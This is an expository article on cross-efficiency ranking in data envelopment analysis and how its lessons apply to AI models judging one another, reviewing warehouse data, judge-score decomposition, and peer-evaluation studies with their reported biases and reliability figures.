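Alcaraz, Ramón and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking ranges in cross-efficiency evaluations*, compute the best and worst rank each unit can take across all the optimal weights of all the units. In the example, A's range is 1, and B and C each have a range of 2 to 3, so the marks establish that A wins but not which unit comes second. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest using the ranges to find units that finish near the top or bottom regardless of the weights, and to check whether an ordinary cross-efficiency ranking is stable.

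The ranges are harder to compute than a single ranking. A later paper with the same main title, *Ranking ranges in cross-efficiency evaluations* (2021), reports that the exact procedure can become very laborious and often fails to find the optimum. It proposes an approximate search instead. A unit can take any place this search finds, but the search may miss a better or worse one. The approximate range can therefore be too narrow and make a ranking look more stable than it is.

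### A test on 102 warehouses

Most examples in this literature are small or invented, but Balk and colleagues compared several versions of cross-efficiency on real warehouse data, which they collected in an online survey in spring 2017. They contacted 1,827 managers and received 131 complete answers. After removing warehouses with fewer than five full-time staff, they had 102, of which 82 were in the Netherlands, 17 in Belgium and 3 in Germany. The four inputs were floor space, staff, the number of different articles in stock and a score for automation. The four outputs were order lines shipped per day, the share of those lines without errors, flexibility, and the number of special services such as extra processing. Ordinary DEA rated 26 of the warehouses efficient, which left them tied for first place.

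Balk and colleagues ran five methods, all with benevolent goals. The "classic" method directly maximises the average of the other units' scores, which modern software can do in seconds. Two more use the linear and composite-unit stand-ins. The fourth is the game. The fifth is multiplicative: it raises each figure to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, instead of adding weighted figures. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

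| Method | Kendall's tau with the classic method | Kendall's tau with ordinary DEA |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 1 | 0.64 |
| Linear stand-in | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Composite-unit stand-in | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Game | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative | 0.67 | 0.53 |

A tau of 0.82 means that the game and the classic method order about 91% of pairs the same way, but they rank different warehouses first. Warehouse 98 came first under the classic method and both stand-ins, warehouse 49 under the game, and warehouse 67 under the multiplicative method. Warehouse 49 was fourth under the classic method and outside the top ten under the multiplicative method. Seven warehouses made the top ten under all five methods. The game agrees more closely with ordinary DEA, as one would expect from a method that moves back towards self-appraisal.

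Balk and colleagues also tested the methods on altered data. They rescaled the inputs of a random tenth of the warehouses by factors from 0.1 to 10, added random errors of up to 25%, and removed between one and six efficient warehouses. In each test, the scores from the classic, linear and game methods changed relatively little, and the multiplicative scores changed much more. The game method took over 70 minutes to compute. The researchers themselves rated the methods on seven criteria, including ease of use and robustness. The classic method and its linear substitute scored 31 points each, the game method 28 and the multiplicative method 16.

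The working paper concluded that the classic method was superior. The published article, *An evaluation of cross-efficiency methods* (2021), added a method for outputs measured only on ordered scales and concluded more cautiously that the standard methods perform as well as newer, more sophisticated ones. It also reports that each method produced a statistically different ranking.

These results are reassuring about the stand-ins, which went wrong in Appa and colleagues' constructed examples but hardly mattered here. But every method was benevolent, so the near-identical rankings at the top of the table don't show how an aggressive secondary goal would have ranked the same warehouses. The disturbance tests also tracked changes in scores, and even a small change in score can swap two neighbours in the ranking.

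### Do the averages measure efficiency?

Førsund (2018), in *New Indication Cross-Efficiency*, disputes the assumption behind all these methods that a cross-efficiency score is worth stabilising. He argues that no strict formal analysis shows that the scores have a clear role in ranking units by efficiency, or that they eliminate unrealistic weights.

The objection rests on the economic meaning of a DEA weight as a shadow price, which is how much a unit's score would change if it had a little more of an output. In the six-unit table, X's weight on the first output is 0.084, so an extra 0.1 of that output would raise X's score by about 0.008. This weight describes X and the part of the frontier nearest to it. When an analyst applies X's weights to R, a specialist on a different part of the frontier, the result doesn't measure how far R is from the frontier. Averaging a column of such results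 combines shadow prices from separate optimization problems, so it is hard to say what the average measures.

Economists can also rank efficient units by super-efficiency, which rescores each one against a frontier built without it. For the three models, it gives B and C 1.25 and A 1.14, so the specialists now rank above the all-rounder. This reversal shows that "best of the efficient units" has no single meaning. A unit gets a high super-efficiency score by being far ahead under its own best weights, and a high cross-efficiency score by doing well under the other units' weights.

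Olesen (2018) replied to Førsund in *Cross Efficiency Analysis and Extended Facets*. He extended the flat faces of the frontier beyond the units that define them, which gave each individual peer appraisal an economic interpretation, but he agreed with Førsund that the averages are very difficult to interpret. Aparicio and Zofío (2021), in *Economic cross-efficiency*, connected cross-efficiency with economic efficiency, which the literature had treated separately.

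The best reply is narrower and relies on the fixed-weight result of Anderson and colleagues. With a single input, the average is each unit's output per unit of input under common weights, which Balk and colleagues call a measure of productivity. This reply fails with several inputs, so Førsund's objection still applies to anyone who wants to tell a warehouse how much it could save. The objection matters less to a committee that only needs an acceptable order for funding projects, since the committee can defend the procedure without claiming that it measures distance from a frontier.

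### Dropping a unit

A ranking that stays the same under every choice of weights may still change when the cohort changes. In the six-unit table, Q is the specialist in the first output and R the specialist in the second. P is efficient and balanced, and like model A it has a range of optimal weights. The range runs from (0.008, 0.076), which favours the second output and therefore R, to (0.084, 0.008), which favours the first output and therefore Q. The table below shows both ends, with the other units' weights unchanged.

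| Cohort | P's weights favour | Average for Q | Average for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six units | Output 2 | 0.506 | 0.763 |
| All six units | Output 1 | 0.626 | 0.653 |
| Without Z | Output 2 | 0.551 | 0.716 |
| Without Z | Output 1 | 0.695 | 0.584 |

With all six units, R beats Q at both ends. It still does if Q's and R's own weights also vary over all their optimal values, so R always ranks fifth and Q always ranks sixth. An analyst who checked these ranking ranges would report that the order of the two is settled.

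If Z is removed, the order of Q and R is no longer fixed. Z is inefficient and ranks in the middle. It doesn't help define the frontier, so removing it leaves every other unit's self-appraisal and optimal weights unchanged. But Z's weights favoured the second output, as Y's do, while X's favour the first. Without Z, X and Y offset each other, and P's weights determine whether Q or R ranks higher. Q and R now both have a ranking range of 4 to 5.

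A secondary goal would settle the order of Q and R, but only on the basis of a 0.01 difference in the other units' average score. In the five-unit cohort, P's weights give the other four units an average of 0.807 if they favour the second output and 0.817 if they favour the first. The aggressive goal selects the lower average, which puts R ahead, and the benevolent goal selects the higher one, which puts Q ahead.

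Balk and colleagues tried averaging only over the weights of efficient units, which would stop Z from having this influence. They reasoned that an inefficient unit's weights largely repeat those of its efficient peers, so including them counts the peers' weights several times. In the warehouse data, this change hardly affected the spread of most methods' scores. In the six-unit example, it makes Z's presence irrelevant, but the order of Q and R then depends on P's weights whether or not Z is included.

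## Which features of cross-efficiency carry over to AI judges?

The warehouse study applied 102 sets of weights to the same table of figures. Changing the weights changed how much an error-free order counted, but not how many orders were error-free. An AI judge supplies the figures as well as the weights. It has to score an answer's accuracy and clarity before weighting them, and two judges may disagree at either step.

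### What goes into a judge's score

When every unit has an input of 1, unit i's weights give unit j a cross-efficiency score of

Eᵢⱼ = w₁ᵢy₁ⱼ + w₂ᵢy₂ⱼ + …

The overall score that AI judge i gives model j has more in it:

Sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + w₁ᵢ(y₁ⱼ + b₁ᵢⱼ) + w₂ᵢ(y₂ⱼ + b₂ᵢⱼ) + … + eᵢⱼ

Here y₁ⱼ is the mark model j deserves on the first criterion, y₂ⱼ is the mark it deserves on the second, and so on. The example of teachers marking essays illustrates the other terms.

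The term aᵢ is judge i's severity, as when a teacher takes five marks off everybody. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of bias in panels of AI judges, measures each judge's offset from the panel's average. The offsets therefore always add up to zero, and any bias that all the judges share remains undetected in the models' scores.

The weights w₁ᵢ, w₂ᵢ and so on are the judge's implicit weights. If one teacher marks mainly for argument and another for spelling, they can agree about every feature of an essay and still give it different grades. The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because a teacher whose marks run from 2 to 10 has more influence on an average than one whose marks run from 6 to 8. DEA's cap of 1 limits this difference, but AI judges have no such cap unless the analyst rescales their scores.

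The term b₁ᵢⱼ is the judge's misreading of model j on the first criterion. A teacher may miss a wrong date, or mistake neat handwriting for careful thought. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked answers against lists of required elements. The judge marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present and 0.1% of the present elements as absent. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the misreading depended heavily on what the judge was looking for.

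The last term, eᵢⱼ, is chance, just as a teacher who marks the same essay twice may give it two different grades. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score the same answers 50 times. Across 29 questions, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from scoring the same material repeatedly. If the runs are independent, averaging five of them would cut that share to about 14%. Averaging does not correct a consistent misreading, such as missing the same wrong date in every run.

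Statistical models of judging split scores in similar ways, but they don't always isolate the weights. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) analyses ratings of summaries on several criteria with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The log-odds that a judge gives one rating instead of the rating just below it are

quality of the summary − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step up the scale.

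The statistical model gives each judge a single severity for all the criteria. If a judge is harsh only about clarity, the model has no separate number for that harshness, so it shows up as poor fit.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes a model-judge interaction term, which measures how far a judge favours one model beyond what the judge's severity and the model's general standing would predict. Differences in weights and in misreading both contribute to it. Adding judges reduces this term, but adding questions does not. If it has a standard deviation of 0.3 marks and there are three judges, the smallest difference between two models that the panel could reliably detect, even with unlimited questions, would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.09/3), or about 0.48 marks, and twelve judges would halve that.

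Overall scores alone can't show whether a judge has unusual weights or has misread an answer. In the earlier example, model A has 8 for accuracy and 8 for clarity, while model C has 4 and 10. A judge that weights the criteria equally but mistakes C's accuracy for 8 gives C 9 and A 8. A judge that reads both models correctly but puts 80% of the weight on clarity gives C 8.8 and A 8. Both judges put C ahead, but the first needs help checking facts, while the second needs a different rubric or at least a discussion of what the evaluation is for.

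### Three ways to build a panel

An evaluator who wants to borrow from cross-efficiency has to decide which parts of the score to leave to the judges.

| Design | Who marks each criterion | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | One shared source | A calculation that favours each model in turn |
| Judges' weights | One shared source | Each judge states them, or an analyst estimates them |
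| Full judging | Each judge separately | Each judge, usually without stating them |

The best-weights design is cross-efficiency itself, with AI models in place of schools. It needs a table of marks that everyone accepts, which could come from automatic tests, human experts or a separate AI judge. If a single AI judge fills in the table, its misreadings affect every row in the same way, so averaging won't expose them. The design also needs many models. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) repeats a rule of thumb that there should be at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs. Five models marked on five criteria would be well below that minimum, and most would probably tie at 1.

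Under the judges' weights design, the table of marks stays the same, but each AI model sets how much each criterion counts. An analyst could instead estimate the weights from past verdicts. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for scoring language models in finance, similarly recommends recording which outputs human reviewers accept or reject, then using regression to find how much each of its seven dimensions affected the decision. It describes this as the most rigorous of five ways to set weights, but collecting the decisions takes time.

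Weights of this kind avoid the problem of choosing among equally good sets, because they don't come from an optimisation. They also lose DEA's guarantee that no peer appraisal exceeds the self-appraisal, because a model may state weights that don't maximise its own score. Suppose A gives equal weights, B puts 70% on accuracy and C puts 60% on accuracy. C then scores 6.4 under its own weights and 7 under A's. The maverick index assumes that self-appraisal is a maximum, so it would have no clear meaning here.

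Full judging needs only the answers, a prompt and access to some models, which explains much of its appeal. Current practice mostly resembles this design. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), for instance, five models wrote assessments of how risky various kinds of merchant are, and the same five then judged the assessments. They all used one rubric with criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and each scored the assessments repeatedly so that the researchers could measure how stable its scores were. A shared rubric gives the judges the same criteria, but each judge still reads the answers itself.

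Some benchmarks come closer to the judges' weights design, although their designers supply the weights. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running a store, bases its main ranking on marks for business results (70%), reliability (20%) and continuity (10%). Moving 20 percentage points from business to reliability changes the order of only one pair among the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. With continuity held at 10%, the published averages imply that the two swap places when reliability's weight reaches about 31%. An evaluator can calculate this in a minute because every set of weights uses the same marks. With full judging, a new set of weights would require new verdicts, which would introduce new misreadings and chance variation.

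### What the average becomes

When all judges use the same marks and there is no cost input, the fixed-weight result of Anderson and colleagues applies directly, so model j's average is W₁y₁ⱼ + W₂y₂ⱼ + …, where W₁, W₂ and so on are the judges' average weights. This holds whether a calculation found the weights or the judges stated them. In the example with stated weights, the judges' weights average 60% for accuracy and 40% for clarity, so A gets 8, B gets 7.6 and C gets 6.4.

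A panel of judges with shared marks is therefore a way of choosing rubric weights. That can still be useful, since the averaged weights may be easier to defend than one developer's. An evaluator should publish the averaged weights. If every judge is given the same stated weights, the panel is redundant.

Full judging adds three things to the average:

average for model j = average severity + (W₁y₁ⱼ + W₂y₂ⱼ + …) + average weighted misreading of j + average chance error.

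If every judge scores every model, including itself, all models face the same average severity, so severity can't affect their order. Leaving out self-appraisals is a natural precaution against self-preference, but it allows severity to affect the order. Suppose five models judge one another, and one of them marks two points lower than the rest. Without self-appraisals, its severity lowers the average score of each of the other four models by half a point but leaves its own average unchanged.

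The misreading term is the main obstacle to treating full judging as cross-efficiency. It can differ for every pair of judge and model, so no fixed set of weights reproduces the ranking. It also includes self-preference, in which a judge reads its own answers too generously. DEA's theory doesn't cover this term because the units in DEA don't read anything.

### DEA on AI models

No published work appears to apply cross-efficiency to AI judges, but researchers have applied DEA to AI models as producers, with computing resources as inputs and performance as output.

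Zhou and colleagues believed they were the first to do so. They compared 14 language models, some trained at several speeds ("learning rates"), for a total of 24 entries. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The outputs were processing speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension. One of the two models rated efficient under constant returns to scale was a simple classifier with a GLUE average of 0.408. The best RoBERTa model, a much larger system, averaged 0.830 but had an efficiency score of only 0.501, which rose to 1 when the researchers allowed for diminishing returns. They acknowledged that setting up and interpreting such an analysis involves much subjectivity.

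*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-efficiency to rank models by performance relative to environmental impact. The single output is a composite of benchmark scores, half from reasoning and knowledge tests and a quarter each from mathematics and coding. The five inputs are the energy used per query and four measures of the data centre's overheads, water use and carbon emissions. In one version of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first with 0.886 and o3-mini third with 0.840, but they swap places in another, with o3-mini at 0.884 and Claude at 0.825. The swap may reflect the different set of models in each version as well as new data.

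The paper should examine the weights used to score each model more closely. Four of the five inputs mostly describe where a model runs. As the paper describes the method, a model's best weights could ignore energy per query and credit the model for running in an efficient building. Peer appraisal would reduce the effect of such weights, but only if most of the other models had better ones.

Later applications have mostly been simpler. *CP-Agent* (2026) compares programming agents on cost per problem and the share of problems solved at the first attempt. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares 318 models on price and quality and finds only two on the frontier, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The average efficiency score is 0.087, which reflects the low price of those two more than the quality of the other 316. *Cost-of-Pass* draws on Farrell's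 theory of efficiency and measures the expected cost of a correct answer, so no choice of weights can remove correctness from the measure.

DEA without inputs is called "benefit of the doubt", and economists first used it to compare countries' economic performance. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) applied it to 39 organisations' use of AI coding tools. It used three measures, two concerning the reuse of stored text and one the share of work sent to expensive models. Seven organisations got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all the weight on one measure. The same thing would happen if the method scored AI models instead of the organisations using them.

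### Can a model choose to ignore correctness?

The most serious objection to the best-weights design is that it lets a model ignore accuracy. Model C's perfect self-appraisal depends only on clarity, so it would get the same score with an accuracy mark of zero. A school may ignore one output because of a legitimate difference in mission, but an AI model has no comparable justification for explaining wrong answers clearly.

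*StoreBench* offers a more extreme case. Its published averages imply that all seven models score about 0.97 or better on continuity. Even Muse Spark 1.2, which comes last in the main ranking with 0.387, could therefore get close to a perfect score by counting only continuity. Because every model could do the same, this one easy criterion makes their self-appraisals nearly useless for telling them apart.

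Peer appraisal helps only if the other models' weights favour correctness. Copies of C would tilt the average just as copies of B did earlier. With two of them in the cohort, C, which is clear but wrong, beats A by 0.855 to 0.840.

The usual response is to restrict the weights. An evaluator could require a mark for accuracy to count at least as much as a mark for clarity, or at least twice as much, and let each model use its best weights within that limit. In the table below, B's weight stays entirely on accuracy, and A has the most even weights each rule allows.

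| Rule | C's self-appraisal | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 0.867 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Accuracy counts at least as much | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.717 |
| Accuracy counts at least twice as much | 0.750 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Both rules stop C from ignoring accuracy, but the stricter one also moves B ahead of A. A and B have the same weighted total, 24, at a ratio of two to one, and B is ahead at any higher ratio. Whoever sets the limit at two therefore also decides how A and B rank, perhaps while thinking only about C.

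The disagreement over weights therefore returns in a milder form. People who want accuracy to count two, three or five times as much as clarity can all accept a minimum of two, even if they would never agree on a single figure. Anderson and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to set such limits because DEA weights have no straightforward financial meaning. This should be less of a problem when every criterion is marked out of 10, because people can debate whether one mark for accuracy is worth at least two for clarity.

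Even a restricted weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Under the two-to-one rule, a model with 1 for accuracy and 10 for clarity would still score 0.5. If some failures are unacceptable however well a model does on other criteria, the evaluator needs a pass-or-fail criterion. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* includes one so that a strong total can't hide a failure on a single critical dimension.

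C fails a pass mark of 5 for accuracy, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to count C's weights. If the evaluator drops C only from the published ranking, A beats B by 0.867 to 0.758, as before. If the evaluator also removes C from the calculation and A keeps its even weights, B beats A by 0.938 to 0.900. The pass mark then determines which models may judge as well as which may win. These are separate questions for AI models, since a model that writes poor answers may still recognise good ones.

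A pass mark also depends on accurate scores. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* made nearly all its errors by crediting answers with things they lacked, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let through more answers than one applied to the correct labels. For a criterion as important as correctness, the evaluator should check a sample of the passes by hand, especially on the few checklist lines where these errors are concentrated.

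## What happens when AI models score one another?

Weak models sometimes judge well. On a 2023 leaderboard of human votes, FastChat-T5, which has only 3 billion parameters, ranked 25th of 28, while Claude 1 ranked second. Yet when FastChat-T5 judged pairs of news summaries, it agreed with people 69% of the time, slightly more often than Claude 1 did. *PRE* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from an early system in which AI models review one another's work.

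In one study, eleven models summarised news articles and answered open-ended questions. Before a candidate judge could vote, it had to pass an exam by agreeing with human preferences in more than 60% of the comparisons. Each judge's influence was proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its rate of agreement with people in the exam. A judge with 75% agreement therefore had about 2.7 times the influence of one with just over 60%.

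When judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, the panel agreed with people 73.3% of the time and GPT-4 alone 69.6%. When they compared summaries in pairs, the panel led by less than a percentage point. Letting every candidate judge with an equal vote made the panel noticeably worse, so the exam mattered. But the exam needed human labels, which peer judging is partly meant to avoid. A successor, *Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024), selects judges without human labels, using traits such as consistency.

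*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) has twelve small open models set tasks for one another instead of taking an exam. In each of 40 rounds, one model writes a task. If the models rate the task highly enough, all twelve answer it and then score every answer, including their own. The scores form a matrix like the one in cross-efficiency. The weight given to a model's scores depends on how well its own answers have scored so far.

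FastChat-T5 gives reason to doubt that good contestants are always good judges, but assuming they are hardly affected AutoBench's ranking. Final scores ranged only from 3.58 to 4.17 out of 5, so the best contestant had about 9.0% of the total influence and the worst had 7.8%, compared with 8.3% each under an equal vote. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the best contestant scored 73% and the worst scored 8%.

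AutoBench's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. (Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.) With the top-ranked model as the only judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. The panel did better on both, but with twelve models the GPQA difference means very little. The peer ranking also had some odd results, such as placing Gemma 7B, which scored 8% on MMLU-Pro, above Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 37%.

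### Who sets the questions and who judges?

Several newer systems also have the contestants write the whole test. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eight models take turns setting a question and supplying a reference answer. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February 2026 under the name PeerRank, has twelve models write, answer and judge questions. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, July 2026), ten models look for one another's weaknesses, but three models outside the contest do the judging.

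| System | Who sets the questions | Who judges | Scoring | Do self-appraisals count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRE, by Chu and colleagues | Researchers, from existing collections | Contestants that pass an exam | 1 to 5, 0 to 100, or pairs | Yes |
| AutoBench, by Loi and colleagues | One contestant per round | All contestants | 1 to 5, with at most 2 if there is any factual error | Yes |
| League of LLMs, by Guo and colleagues | Each contestant in turn | All contestants, with a reference answer | Ranking for mathematics, 0 to 100 for programming | No |
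| Agents-as-Peers, by Margalit and colleagues | Every contestant | All contestants | 1 to 10, with correctness first | No |
| LivingArena, by Chen, Tu and colleagues | Each contestant, for one opponent at a time | Three outside models | Right or wrong, by majority | None given |

Writing a sound question is a separate skill from answering one. In LivingArena, a question reaches the opponent only if all three outside judges accept it. Over 3,600 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the accepted questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest rate among the ten models. Some rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the stated answer. Others asked what code would print but didn't specify the language version, which the result depended on. The models' rankings as questioners and as answerers had a correlation of 0.758.

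Systems differ in how they handle faulty questions. In League of LLMs, at least three people checked every question and reference answer and found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. In AutoBench, the competing models vote on each task. Agents-as-Peers uses every question as written, including one that asked about "[a specified country or region]" without naming one.

Models can also judge one another's answers to questions that none of them wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank the answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

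### The Agents-as-Peers experiment

Of these systems, Agents-as-Peers comes closest to the full judging design, and Margalit and colleagues published the most detailed checks on it. Their study used twelve models that were current in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice, for a total of 420. All twelve then answered every question in at most 200 words. For current events, they received the results of a shared web search.

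Each model scored every answer from 1 to 10. Under the rubric, which set no numerical weights, judges were to put correctness ahead of eloquence, penalise unsupported details such as invented dates, and use the full range of scores. The ranking leaves out self-appraisals, so each answer should have eleven scores from other models. With 12 models and 420 questions, that makes 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 scores, although only 257 of the questions have a complete set.

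The models judged everything three times, under different conditions:

- random answer order, with the models' names visible
- fixed answer order, with the names hidden
- random answer order, with the names hidden.

The ranking uses only the scores from the last condition, and the other conditions help to measure bias. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. With a fixed order, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. The judges may have favored the first answer because of its position, but the same model always came first, so they may instead have been reacting to something about that model's answers. Rotating the models through the positions would separate the two explanations.

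On average, peers scored a model's answers only 0.04 points higher when the model had written the question itself. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were exceptions. Gemini scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, and Grok scored 0.47 points lower.

A more serious problem was repetition. Six models wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. One of the researchers went through all 420 questions and found 346 distinct tasks. About 38% of the reasoning questions were redundant, compared with 2% of the creative ones. When the models being tested also write the test, their shared habits determine how much each kind of question counts, much as near-copies of a unit skew the weights in cross-efficiency. The repetition isn't obviously unfair, since every model faces the same questions, but it favors models that are good at well-known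 puzzles.

### Do peer scores track correctness?

Margalit and colleagues ran the same judging procedure on questions with known answers, so they could compare each model's average peer score with its actual accuracy. They used 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, and 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The Pearson correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

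This is good evidence that better models get higher peer scores on these tests. But each correlation is based on only twelve points, one per model. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.97 for TruthfulQA and 0.60 to 0.96 for GSM8K. On GSM8K, most of the models were close to the maximum, and the correlation between the two rankings was lower, at 0.763. A correlation also can't show whether the peer scores are too generous, because adding two points to every model's score would leave it unchanged.

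Self-appraisals did much worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.538. Self-preference may explain part of the gap. Self-appraisals are also at a disadvantage because each comes from a different judge, so a harsh judge looks like a weak model, while peer averages come from nearly the same eleven judges for every model. DEA's self-appraisals have a similar weakness. It is reasonable to conclude that self-appraisals are a worse guide than peer scores, but the interval around 0.538, from slightly below zero to 0.85, is too wide to say how much worse.

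The models' own questions had no answer key, so one of the researchers rated a sample of answers by hand. Of these ratings, 540, covering 45 questions, could be compared with the peer scores, and the correlation was only 0.520. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.904, so it doesn't show that peer judging works far less well on open questions. The 0.520 compares scores for single answers, whereas the 0.904 compares averages over 264 questions, in which a judge's mistakes on individual answers can cancel out.

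The correlation of 0.520 may understate the agreement for two more reasons. About 90% of the answers in the wider sample got at least 7 out of 10 from the human rater, and a correlation tends to be low when most of the scores are close together. The rater's own inconsistency would lower it further, though nobody can tell by how much with a single rater. But the rater helped design the system, so even this modest agreement isn't fully independent support. A fairer comparison would have several outside raters score each model's answers to many questions.

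Single answers are easier to judge when there is a definite right answer. In *CoEval* (2026), a panel of strong models from different companies scored 573 answers from three weaker models, and the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with correctness. The panel also ranked the three models correctly. However, the judges were stronger than the models they scored and weren't being scored themselves, advantages that models of equal strength don't have when they judge one another.

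### Agreement, severity and Elo

In Agents-as-Peers, Margalit and colleagues correlated the scores that each pair of judges gave the same answers. The correlation averaged 0.609 over the 66 pairs, so individual judges differ a good deal, but an average over eleven of them is much steadier. If every pair correlated at 0.609, the averages of two panels of eleven judges would correlate at about 0.94, by a standard formula from educational testing. Such scores would be repeatable but not necessarily correct, since the judges may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

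Judges also differed in severity, and the higher-ranked models tended to be harsher judges. Margalit and colleagues tried two corrections. The first rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, and the second subtracted an estimate of each judge's fixed severity. The corrected rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.979 and 0.993 with the original ranking. The top five models stayed in order, and no model moved more than two places.

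The corrections made so little difference largely because the panel had twelve models. Leaving out self-appraisals favours harsh judges, but a judge that marks one point lower than the rest lowers each rival's average by only 1/11 of a point, or 0.09.

A judge's severity matters much more when different models face different judges. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations and found that the average score a judge gave ranged from 0.404 to 0.720. Changing the judge affected a score about as much as changing the model. Severity therefore had a small effect in Agents-as-Peers because nearly every judge scored every model, and it could have a larger effect in a cheaper system where each judge scores only some of the models.

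Changing how the scores are combined had a larger effect. Margalit and colleagues applied Elo, the chess rating system, to about 254,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one judge scored both answers, and the answer with the higher score won. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Ties made up 35% of the pairs. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.755 with the ranking by average score.

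Elo ignores the margin of a win, so 10 against 3 counts the same as 8 against 7. It also gives later games more influence, although the order of these games has no meaning. The 0.755 can't show which of these features changed the models' positions, and Margalit and colleagues treat it only as a rough check. Repeating the calculation with the games in many random orders would show how much of the change came from their order. Until then, the figure is a reason to distrust exact positions in the ranking, especially among models with similar averages.

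### Repeatability and the OpenAI family

*League of LLMs* tested repeatability more directly by running the whole contest five times each for mathematics and programming. Each run had eight questions, one from each model, and cost a few dollars. The main measure was top-k consistency, or how much the k best models overlap from run to run. It was 70.7% for the top four in mathematics.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because two random sets of four models out of eight would overlap by 50% on average. Agreement on the single best model was only 43%, though chance would give 12.5%. A single run of eight questions is evidently too short to pick a winner reliably. Across all five runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first in mathematics, averaging 5.14 out of 6 against 4.19 for DeepSeek-R1.

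The rankings also agreed fairly well with established tests. Guo and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.74 with MATH500 in mathematics and 0.93 with LiveCodeBench in programming. Judges had a reference answer, which should have made mistakes easier to spot, but the final rankings stayed largely the same when the researchers removed it. As in the other studies, the number of models is small. With only eight ranks, one or two models trading places can change the correlation considerably.

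Guo and colleagues' best-known finding is that models may favour others from the same company. In programming, the three OpenAI models gave one another's answers an average of 79.94 out of 100, and gave other models' answers 70.94. Guo and colleagues suggest that shared training data or style may be responsible, but acknowledge that the OpenAI models may have written better programs.

Their published averages allow a check on this. Across all the judges, the three OpenAI models averaged 77.5 and the other five 70.1. Every judge scored every other model equally often, so subtracting the OpenAI judges' share leaves the scores from the other judges. Those scores were also higher for the OpenAI answers, by about 7 points. Favouritism can therefore explain only about 2 of the 9 points, and the paper's significance test doesn't show whether those 2 points are more than chance. For the two DeepSeek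 models, the gap between scores inside and outside the family was only 0.85 points.

A gap in one judge's scores means little without the other judges' scores for the same answers. Full judging provides those scores automatically, which is one of its advantages over using a single judge.

### Can a whole cohort agree and be wrong?

Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, adding more judges only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Loi and colleagues acknowledge this danger in AutoBench and call it an "echo chamber".

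In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often AI judges are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from equally accurate but independent judges would almost always have been right.

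Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The failure rate on clear factual questions could be lower. Still, the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would, even though they came from seven developers.

In Agents-as-Peers, eleven of the answers that the human rater checked relied on a false premise about a conference. The judges had no web access, so a judge that would have made the same mistake had little chance of noticing it.

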